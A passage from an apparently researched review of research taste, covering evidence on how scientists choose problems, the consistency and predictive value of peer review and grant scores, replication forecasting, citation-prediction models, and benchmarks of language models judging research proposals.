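Taken literally, the model has scientists picking projects at random, with p as a project's potential and Q as what a scientist makes of it. On that reading, Q reflects execution rather than taste. But Q could also reflect taste, because the two can't be told apart from citations. If a physicist always picks projects with twice the usual potential, her papers get twice the citations, just as they would if she picked at random and carried out the work twice as well. Consistently good taste therefore raises Q, while a single inspired choice is counted in p, as luck.

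Q also includes every other lasting advantage a scientist has. Sinatra and colleagues suggest that education, institution, gender and the size of the field may influence Q, but they say its origin is unknown. They did find that leaving out any one collaborator makes little difference to it.

Reputation may also play a part. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), a reply to Sinatra and colleagues, cites evidence from misprints that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. It argues that an updated model of such copying could also explain the original findings. However, Wang and Barabási report that in carefully controlled comparisons, a scientist's status had only a modest, short-lived effect on citations, so reputation probably doesn't explain all of Q.

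The stability of Q is hard to reconcile with the view that Q consists mostly of taste and that taste improves with experience. Sinatra and colleagues compared Q in the first and second halves of 823 careers of at least 50 papers each. In 95% of the careers, Q changed no more than chance would explain. The test could easily miss a modest improvement in one person, because with 25 papers in each half, luck often shifts the estimate by 30%. But a general improvement should have shown up across so many careers. Perhaps physicists learn most of their taste as students, before their publication records begin, or perhaps taste is a small part of Q.

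Even so, the spread of Q gives a rough ceiling on how much consistent differences in taste affected these physicists' citations, provided that those with better taste were not worse at other things. A physicist two standard deviations above the average, or in about the top 2%, gets 2.5 times as many citations for a paper of the same potential. Under the model, a physicist with an average Q would need to write about 2,200 papers for the best of them to be cited as much as the best of 100 by the higher-Q physicist. If Q were entirely taste, an AI system with average taste would have to complete about 22 times as many projects to match that physicist's best paper. That is practical when an experiment takes five minutes but not when it takes a year. The real disadvantage is presumably smaller, since Q includes much besides taste.

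This ceiling applies only to average taste. All of these physicists had lasted at least 20 years in research, so they probably all chose problems reasonably well. Similarly, differences in eyesight explain little about which airline pilots are best because nobody with very poor eyesight becomes a pilot, but pilots still need to see well. An AI system with much worse taste than any working physicist could lose far more than the spread of Q suggests.

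### How scientists choose problems

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) studied the choices themselves. It used 6.5 million biomedical abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals if the same article involved both. Of the links in articles published between 1983 and 2008, about 86% repeated a known link, 12% were new links between known chemicals, and 2% involved a chemical that was new to the network. These shares hardly changed over the period, although the number of untried links for every known one rose from 22 to 188.

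Riskier work received more citations on average, but its citations also varied more. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.4 citations, those with a new link averaged 11.0, and those with a new chemical averaged 12.9. These figures leave out projects that produced no paper, so Foster and colleagues calculated how often a risky project would have to succeed to be worth choosing for its citations:

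success rate needed = success rate of safe projects × (citations of a safe paper / citations of a risky paper)

If 80% of safe projects lead to a paper, a project seeking a new link has to succeed 61% of the time to match a safe project's average citations, and one introducing a new chemical 52% of the time. Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed so often. They concluded that safe projects bring more citations on average and that scientists who take risks are hoping for exceptional success. However, they had no data on failures, so this conclusion depends on their guess about how risky the projects are.

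Winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists, and winners of the most elite prizes also made more new links between closely related chemicals. Great scientists may be better at picking which risks to take, but winners would also have taken more risks than other scientists if everyone picked projects at random and only risky projects could win prizes. To show taste, a study would have to find that prizewinners' risky projects succeed more often than other scientists' risky projects, which would require a record of the failures.

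Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, asked whether biomedicine as a whole could choose its experiments better. They treated science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a network of links between molecules, and measured efficiency by how many experiments it took to find a given share of the links known today (Ball, *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*). They tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer (UChicago Medicine, *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, 2015). The efficient strategies took more risks as a field matured and looked for more distant connections. Real scientists instead concentrated increasingly on molecules that others had already studied heavily.

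Scientists could therefore have found the same links with less work by planning which experiments to run, and the gain would have been largest in mature fields. But the measure gives every link the same value, so a strategy could score well by finding many links that nobody needs. It also counts only links that scientists eventually found. An outside researcher made a related objection to the research on risk-taking, telling Inside Science that synthesis and step-by-step progress may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation.

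Conservative choices aren't necessarily a sign of poor taste. Rzhetsky and colleagues think these choices probably help scientists' careers even though they slow science down. A young researcher who needs publications may see which experiment would teach the field most and sensibly choose a safer one. AI systems have no careers to protect, so developers could direct them to the riskier experiments. But a system trained to predict citations or journal acceptance might learn the scientists' caution.

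Research on other biological networks suggests that scientists have some ability to recognize what matters. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, traced three decades of discoveries about how genes and proteins interact in baker's yeast. Scientists tended to study important subjects earlier, but they also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. This preference may come partly from what scientists happen to read. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists connected only a small percentage of the available facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and did so faster when the facts were close together in the citation network. An AI system that can read the whole literature could look for more distant connections, but it would still have to judge which were worth testing.

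None of these studies separates taste from everything else that makes a scientist successful, and they mostly concern physics and biomedicine. No comparable estimate seems to exist for AI researchers, so forecasters of AI progress have to assume how widely taste varies among them.

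## How well people and statistical models foresee which research succeeds

Chance limits how well any person or AI system can learn to foresee which research succeeds. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, luck accounts for 82% of the variation in impact between single papers. But luck in that model includes everything that differs between papers by the same scientist, and an expert might have foreseen some of it. To find out how much, researchers have compared forecasts with later outcomes.

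Forecasters do badly either because the outcome was unpredictable or because they missed available clues. Better judgment could help only in the second case.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two committees, which reviewed them independently. They revisited this experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Their successors repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

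| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Share with conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. They agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only 3 were on both lists.

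The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. If two quantities are normally distributed and correlate at r, the chance that they put a random pair of papers in the same order is:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.59 therefore means that the two committees would agree about which of two papers was better roughly 70% of the time. A judge who knew exactly what reviewers in general think of every paper would give scores that correlate with one committee's at √0.59 ≈ 0.77, because that committee's scores contain its own noise. The judge would put pairs of papers in the committee's order only about 78% of the time. An AI system that predicts review scores has the same limit unless it knows who the reviewers are, although it can do better on pairs with a large gap in quality.

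The noise comes largely from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence divided each score into three parts:

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own view of this paper

The part of the scores that reviewers agreed on had a variance of 1.28, differences in how lenient or harsh reviewers were had a variance of 0.24, and opinion that other reviewers did not share had a variance of 1.27. After correcting for leniency and harshness, about half of the remaining variation was therefore unshared opinion. Adding reviewers averages out some of this, but each additional reviewer helps less.

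More recent conferences seem to be about as inconsistent. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores from nine years of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate what a second committee would have decided. The estimated rate of conflicting decisions was 20% to 25%, with no reliable trend between 2017 and 2025, although submissions grew 24-fold. The method probably underestimates the rate somewhat. When Huang compared it with the 2021 experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, it gave 21.9% instead of the actual 26.6%.

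### Review scores and later citations

Two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence note that committees would be very consistent if they accepted papers with the longest reference lists. They therefore looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers seven years later, and compared the logarithm of the citation count with several scores that reviewers had given. The last column below converts their correlations with the formula above:

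| Score | Papers | Correlation with citations | Implied pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accepted | 0.05 | 52% |
| Potential for major impact | Accepted | 0.16 | 55% |
| Reviewer's confidence in the review | Accepted | 0.25 | 58% |
| Quality | Rejected | 0.22 | 57% |

Among accepted papers, the quality score barely predicted citations. Reviewers did slightly better when asked directly about impact. The best predictor was their confidence in their own reviews, perhaps because reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which also attract more citations.

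Quality scores predicted citations better among the rejected papers, so reviewers seem to recognize weak papers more reliably than they rank good ones. They still made some large mistakes, including rejecting a paper that collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and the ones they could not trace were probably weaker on average.

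Low correlations between quality scores and citations are only partly the reviewers' fault, because the quality score also covered rigor, and a rigorous paper on a subject that few people study will attract few citations. But the reviewers also had an advantage over someone choosing a project, since they could see the results.

### How selection hides a correlation

The correlation of 0.05 among accepted papers also understates what the reviewers knew, because acceptance depended on their scores. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives the example of a test for trainee pilots whose scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training. Among the top 13% of applicants, the correlation was only 0.18, so a school that admitted only those applicants and then checked its test would have thought it nearly worthless.

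For normally distributed scores and a relationship that is equally strong throughout the range, the correlation left after selection is:

r after selection = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of the scores among the selected cases, divided by the standard deviation among all cases. If a funder picks the top 20% of proposals, u is about 0.47, and a correlation of 0.30 across all proposals shrinks to 0.15 among the winners. In the NeurIPS data, where about a quarter of the papers got in, a correlation of 0.10 across all submissions would shrink to 0.05 among the accepted papers. Given the sample size, the true correlation across all submissions could be nearly 0.3.

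Selection can also hide agreement between reviewers. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration in which grant reviewers agree reasonably well overall, but their measured agreement often falls to zero within a group of proposals of similar quality.

### The dispute over grant scores

Judging grant proposals is closer to problem selection than judging finished papers is, because reviewers see proposals before researchers have done most of the work. The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gives each proposal a percentile score from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

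Two analyses of the same NIH data appear to conflict. The first covered more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants whose review scores were one standard deviation worse tended to receive 15% fewer citations. They also led to 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. The relationship with citations and publications hardly weakened after controlling for applicants' career stage, past grants and institutions, so the reviewers were probably not just rewarding strong track records.

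*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) then examined only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, the range in which NIH makes most of its difficult decisions. Scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. A random grant from the more cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less cited half 54% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.54). Among grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

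Both analyses found a real but very weak relationship, so their results are more compatible than they look. In the first analysis, the papers from each grant received an average of 291 citations in total, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop is therefore about 44 citations, or 8% of a standard deviation, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08. Fang and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of 0.09. A relationship this weak can still matter to an agency that awards thousands of grants, but it is almost useless for choosing between two good proposals.

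Fang and colleagues suggest that agencies could identify the top 20% of proposals and choose among them at random. Only proposals with scores of 2 or better stood out clearly from the rest, and that difference could partly reflect reputation, since famous scientists may receive both better scores and more citations.

The correlation is weak partly because it was measured only among funded proposals. Under the assumptions of the formula above, a correlation of 0.19 across all proposals would fall to 0.09 among the top 20%. Even a correlation of 0.19 would mean a pairwise accuracy of only about 56%. The estimate of 0.19 depends heavily on the formula's assumptions, because nobody knows how the unfunded proposals would have turned out.

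Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at NIH, think the funded grants cannot show whether reviewers foresee success. About 15% of them were funded ahead of proposals with better scores because NIH staff thought they were promising. Staff also negotiated changes to many projects, so the research differed from the plan that reviewers had scored. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* argues that if reviewers can foresee success, better scores should still go with more citations among funded projects. This is reasonable, but the formula shows how faint the pattern could be. The evidence from other funders is also mixed. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, found a moderate correlation between scores and citations among the 227 projects that one program funded out of 2,063 applications.

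Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, tried to correct for selection using 16,636 individual evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, including rejected ones. They modeled each proposal's chance of getting funded, then adjusted for it when relating scores to later publications, citations and public attention. To separate the two steps, they used the number of proposals each reviewer had to read that month, assuming that a heavy workload affects funding decisions but not the quality of the research.

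Overall, scores still predicted outcomes weakly at best, but scores from reviewers whose publications were close to the proposal's subject were strong predictors. These experts were accurate when they disliked a proposal but made large errors when they were enthusiastic. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions than others, although their scores predicted outcomes no better.

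This is the best evidence here that reviewers can foresee something about research not yet done, and that some of the weakness in other studies comes from asking the wrong people. The foundation did not assign reviewers at random, so mainstream proposals might have been both easier to judge and more likely to go to a specialist. The results suggest that anyone collecting ratings to train an AI system should choose raters who know the subject well, whether or not they are famous, and trust their criticism more than their praise.

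### Forecasting the results of experiments

People do better at forecasting whether a published finding will replicate, meaning that other researchers will find the same effect when they repeat the study with new participants. In a prediction market on replication, researchers trade contracts using tokens that convert to real money at the end. A contract pays one token if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. A trader who thinks success is 70% likely expects to gain by buying below 0.70 and selling above it, so the final price serves as the group's estimate of the probability.

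Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran such markets on psychology studies. Later projects did the same for other fields, including the one in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four projects, counting a price of 0.50 or more as a forecast of success. The survey column shows how often the same traders' average answer was right before the markets opened, and the last column shows how often someone would be right by always guessing the more common outcome:

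| Findings | Number | Replicated | Markets right | Survey right | Constant guess right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 37.5% | 70% | 58% | 62.5% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, repeated in many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

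The markets' overall accuracy of 73% is well above guessing, but results varied a lot between projects, and in economics the markets did no better than making the same prediction for every finding. Traders were also too optimistic: the average price implied a 63% chance of replication, but 49% of the findings replicated.

Some of the difference between projects probably comes from the replications themselves. A small replication can fail by chance even when the effect is real, which no forecaster can foresee. The *Nature* and *Science* project used much larger samples than the first psychology project. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* partly explains its own good result this way. In that study, groups discussed each claim and correctly predicted the outcomes of 84% of 25 replications.

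The largest recent effort, a US government program called SCORE, published its main results in 2026. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers, one mostly through markets and the other through structured discussion. Researchers could check the forecasts against replications for only 37 of the papers. The markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%, and both had an AUC of 0.76. With so few outcomes, chance could easily shift either accuracy by ten percentage points, but the figures agree with the earlier ones.

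Computers did worse in the same program. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that three automated systems partly matched human opinions about the claims but could not predict which would replicate. The nonprofit Center for Open Science then held a public competition. In the first round, no team's Brier score beat the 0.25 that results from always predicting a 50% chance. In the second round, nearly all the models beat it, and *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports a median accuracy of 63%, up from 51%.

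The last round tested whether this progress would carry over to a new field, health behavior. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The models still distinguished fairly well between claims that replicated and claims that didn't. Of the claims they rated in the top fifth, 61% replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. But the models were overconfident, and the round covered only 41 claims.

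Forecasters can also predict results that nobody has published. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academic experts to predict how much effort online workers would put into pressing two keys under 15 different incentives, such as higher pay or a donation to charity. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. More senior and more cited experts were no more accurate than the others. As a group, the experts predicted the amount of effort better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives, and a ranking is often all a researcher needs when deciding which experiment to run.

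### Why importance is harder to foresee than replication

Whether a finding replicates depends mostly on whether the effect is real and how large it is, and both are already fixed when traders place their bets. The original paper contains clues to each. Gordon and colleagues found that the original p-value, which measures how easily chance alone could have produced a result at least as strong, was related to whether a finding replicated.

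A result's importance depends on future events much more than its truth does. Another laboratory could repeat the Swahili experiment next month and confirm that training on the text sixteen times is worse than training on it four times. But if someone released a huge collection of new Swahili text a year later, developers would have much less need to repeat any of it, and the result would be much less useful even though it was still true. Even a skilled reader couldn't have learned this from the original paper, though someone who knew the collection was coming might have chosen another project.

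Feedback on importance is also slower and less clear than the yes-or-no result of a replication. Importance is heavy-tailed too, so a funder looking for major discoveries has to find a few extreme cases among thousands of respectable projects, while the markets only had to sort findings into two groups of about equal size. A forecaster who is right about replication 73% of the time may therefore be far worse at predicting which problems are worth choosing.

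### Statistical models of citations and topics

Statistical models can forecast importance without understanding the research, by looking for patterns in how scientists cite and combine earlier work. In 2013, Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási published a formula for the number of citations a paper has collected t years after publication:

c(t) = m × [exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1]

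Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The constant m is about 30, roughly the number of references in a typical paper. The other three parameters vary by paper. λ is the paper's fitness (its lasting appeal), μ determines how soon its citations arrive, and σ determines how long they keep coming. As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and the paper's total citations approach m × (exp(λ) − 1). A paper with a fitness of 1 eventually gets about 52 citations, and one with a fitness of 2 gets about 190.

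The model needs several years of a paper's citations to estimate these numbers, so it can't help anyone decide what to work on. It also assumes a single rise and decline, so it can't predict sleeping beauties. Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks argued in 2014 that it was poor even at its intended task. When they repeated the analysis, the model made enormous errors for about 15% of papers, and using the early citation count as the forecast worked better. Language models trained on citation data, by contrast, need only a paper's title and abstract.

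Other models forecast topics instead of papers. For the Science4Cast benchmark, the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues built a network of about 64,000 concepts from more than 143,000 AI papers, linking two concepts if a paper mentioned both. Programs had to predict which unlinked concepts researchers would connect over the next few years. The best programs used carefully chosen network features, outperforming those that learned everything from the raw network. In a follow-up called Impact4Cast, Xuemei Gu and Krenn used more than 21 million papers to predict which new pairs of concepts would become highly cited. The AUC was above 0.9 in most of their experiments.

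An AUC that high isn't directly comparable with the 0.54 for grant scores, because most pairs of concepts are obviously unpromising and rejecting them raises a program's AUC. Suppose that researchers will connect 1,000 out of a million pairs, and that a program flags 80% of those and 15% of the rest, which is about what an AUC of 0.9 allows. It will flag roughly 150,000 pairs, and only about one in 190 will be right. Raising the threshold would shorten the list but miss more of the real connections, so these models are better for narrowing a search than for choosing a project.

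These models also learn researchers' preference for familiar subjects, because they are scored as correct when they reject a valuable pair of concepts that nobody pursues. A network made from existing concepts cannot represent an idea that requires a new one.

DELPHI, a model James Weis and Joseph Jacobson introduced in 2021, comes closest to an early warning system for important papers. Trained on 42 biotechnology journals, it tracks how a paper's connections to authors, journals and other papers develop soon after publication, and predicts whether the paper will end up among the most central 5% in its network. In a blinded test on past data, it identified 19 of 20 technologies that experts considered seminal, but that figure alone doesn't show how many unimportant papers it would also have flagged. Weis and Jacobson also listed 50 papers from 2018 that DELPHI predicted would reach the top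 5%. These predictions allow a fairer test because the papers' later influence was not yet known.

Critics worried more about what would happen if funders used DELPHI than about its accuracy. Some of its inputs reflect the standing of authors and journals, so funders who relied on it could direct money to researchers who already have plenty. Those researchers would then publish more and attract more citations, and the forecasts would come true even if other projects had been just as good.

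## How well language models judge research papers and proposals

A language model can read the research itself, unlike the statistical models that forecast success from citations and networks. Researchers test its judgment by comparing its choices with experts' preferences, conference decisions or the work's later impact. Results on one of these measures do not carry over to the others. Models such as Tong and colleagues' judge predict well which of two published papers will get more citations, but models have done much worse at predicting which of two proposals an expert prefers.

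### Expert preferences between proposals

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher prefers. They built the test in five steps:

1. They collected 93 project proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked backward from these to questions that might have motivated them, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. After several rounds of grading, mostly by AI, three proposals remained for each of 45 questions.
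3. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four of them covered each question.
4. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
5. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

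The discussion and the confidence filter made researchers agree much more often. Before the discussion, their preferences matched those of their colleagues 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. After it, strongly confident preferences matched 68% of the time. On the final pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers from outside the discussion agreed with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Averaging two partners' original scores did not help, so the discussions did more than cancel out random errors. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 23%, the two had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize.

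The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the average was 52%. On 92 pairs, the standard error of the best score is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.051

The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 judges, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60% on average. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which suggests some skill, but the ranking of the models means little. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict the researcher's choice and 62% when asked for its own.

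The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, this calculation treats the pairs as independent, although they share only 50 proposals and one researcher supplied about 40% of the right answers. On the 52 pairs that remain without the four most common proposals, the researchers' agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Baig and colleagues also chose their filters partly because these raised agreement in the same data, so the researchers' 77% agreement may be somewhat too high.

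Even if the gap were certain, it would not show that the researchers have better taste, because nobody carried out the projects. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. The researchers' advantage also applies only to clear cases, since they hardly agreed with one another about ordinary pairs.

The test may be unusually hard for language models because one of them wrote and graded the proposals. The grading probably removed the weaknesses that models detect most easily, leaving differences they are worse at detecting. Opus 4.6 itself scored only 45%. The proposals were at least realistic. In an earlier blind trial, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals from a different AI system in a real selection round for the fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last, but nobody noticed that an AI had written them.

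Some of the models' errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by an average of up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points.

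Baig and colleagues also had five models compare the proposals in each pair on importance and novelty. The models' choices closely followed their importance ratings (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings barely predicted the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). The models' novelty ratings predicted the researchers' choices much better (0.36 to 0.51) but had little connection with the models' choices. The models therefore gave too little weight to useful information they had about the proposals.

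### Novelty

Models' novelty ratings are less reliable when they compare AI-written questions with human ones. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) used AI to reconstruct the research questions behind well-cited computer science papers. They then gave models the earlier work that inspired each paper and asked for five new questions. For 50 of the papers, two experts and two models judged whether the paper's question or the best of five from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was less obvious. The experts did not know which question came from the paper.

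| Judge | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

Part of this reversal comes from the scoring. GPT-5.5 won a model's vote if any of its five questions scored higher than the authors' single question. A judge that scored all six at random would favor GPT-5.5 about five times in six, ignoring ties. The experts' preference for the authors' questions is better evidence, although the two experts agreed only 60% of the time.

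The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too closely tied to the earlier papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini directly how closely each question was tied to its sources, it rated the authors' questions 0.47 out of 3 on average and GPT-5.5's least closely tied questions 1.35. As in TASTE, the model could recognize a relevant feature but did not use it properly in its overall judgment.

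A model can also judge correctly that a question is unstudied but fail to make this clear in its ordinary answer. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) gave models 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers plainly stated this, and they tended to make open questions sound partly studied. Building the answers from the model's separate judgments raised that 8% to 95%. A researcher who casually asks a chatbot whether an idea is new may therefore abandon a good one.

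### Soundness

A proposal can be new and important but describe an experiment that cannot answer its question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice this, using proposals made by removing the results from 1,099 submissions to the ICLR conference. It labels each proposal sound or unsound by reviewers' soundness scores, leaving out papers on which reviewers disagreed or gave middling scores.

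On average, 12 models approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. With stricter instructions, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but their approval of the sound ones fell to 36%. These figures make it possible to calculate how often a model would prefer the sound proposal in a random pair, if it chose at random whenever it gave both the same verdict:

pairwise accuracy = (share of sound approved + share of unsound rejected) / 2

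The result was 59% with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones. The strict instructions made the models harsher but no better at telling the two kinds apart. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 70% with the ordinary instructions but rejected every proposal with the strict ones.

The reviewers had seen the results, which could have affected their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results, one researcher for each. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. But when Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Models can screen out obviously flawed proposals but will miss many subtler mistakes.

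Other comparisons with people have had mixed results. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports that no general model's ratings of AI-written ideas had a correlation above 0.35 with scientists' ratings, which implies a pairwise accuracy of about 61%. These models are now old, and they gave most ideas similar scores in the upper middle of the scale. Agreement was better in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), where Tong and colleagues' judge matched human annotators on 46 of 60 choices about which proposal would have more impact. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judging completed AI-written reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other. That test had only ten pairs of reports, so the true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

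### Conference decisions and automated peer review

Conferences judge far more papers than any panel recruited for an experiment, though human committees often disagree about the same paper. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared models' scores for 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 with the conference's decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a random accepted paper a higher score than a random rejected one 71% of the time. A second human committee would do so about 79% of the time, assuming that a quarter of papers are accepted and that the two committees' scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.59, as they did at NeurIPS in 2021. The model was therefore useful but probably somewhat worse than a second committee at predicting the conference's decisions.

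On another measure, Sonnet's scores were closer to the human average than an individual reviewer's were (0.88 compared with 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is weak evidence that Sonnet judges papers better than people do, because a judge who gives nearly every paper a middling score can also stay close to the average. *Style over Substance?* also notes that agreement with human reviewers does not rule out a systematic bias towards certain kinds of writing.

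AAAI, another large AI conference, tried AI-generated reviews in its 2026 review process. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) concludes that the system worked at the scale of the conference, that its reviews helped authors and human reviewers, and that AI and people had complementary strengths. OpenAI sponsored the trial by paying for the use of its models. However, a review can be helpful without requiring much taste. For example, an AI system can find a mistake in a proof even if it can't judge whether the theorem matters.

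*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that the machine-learning conference ICML ran in 2026. It compared reviewers who were allowed limited help from language models with reviewers who were allowed none. Permission made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer but had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. In a survey afterward, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, which would have made any effect harder to detect. People also remained responsible for the verdicts, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if models decided which papers to accept.

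### Later impact

Some tests compare models' predictions with later outcomes, because experts and committees can be wrong about what will matter. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models records of language-processing research up to a cutoff date and asked about papers published later. In one task, a model saw the titles, abstracts and author lists of four papers from the same conference and had to predict which would be cited most. Letting models search the older records raised their average accuracy on the citation tasks by about 10 percentage points. The citation counts came from November 2025, within a year of publication, so they measure early attention rather than lasting influence.

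Searching hardly helped models predict awards. Ye and colleagues asked models to place 122 papers in one of four tiers, from acceptance in a secondary publication to a best paper award. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Poor taste doesn't fully explain these scores, because 29% of the runs they examined reached their step limit before finishing, and many wrong answers came from trouble finding or handling the records. Awards are also hard for anyone to predict, since the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 hardly agreed on which papers were outstanding.

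Jiang's *HindSight* scored AI-written ideas by whether they matched later well-cited papers, and compared these scores with a model judge's ratings. Of the ideas written after a literature search, 81% matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of those written without one. Yet the judge rated the ideas written without a search higher for both novelty and expected impact. It gave 8 out of 10 to a broad game-theoretic framework for AI alignment that matched nothing, but 7.33 to a specific proposal for making image generators more efficient, which anticipated a real paper. Only its feasibility ratings rose with the match scores (a correlation of 0.25, among ideas written after a search). The scoring method explains part of this pattern, because a vague idea is less likely to resemble any particular paper, and Jiang used only one fairly small model as the judge. Even so, a laboratory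 that funded the ideas this judge rated highest would have favored grand proposals over workable ones.

Models also predict a paper's impact less well when they can't see its results. In December 2025, researchers took 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, removed the results and asked models which papers had gained citations fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all ineffective at this, even when given summaries of 300 to 400 words. When Gemini read the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results, the correlation between its ranking and the real one was about 0.53.

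### Why models do better on citations than on proposals

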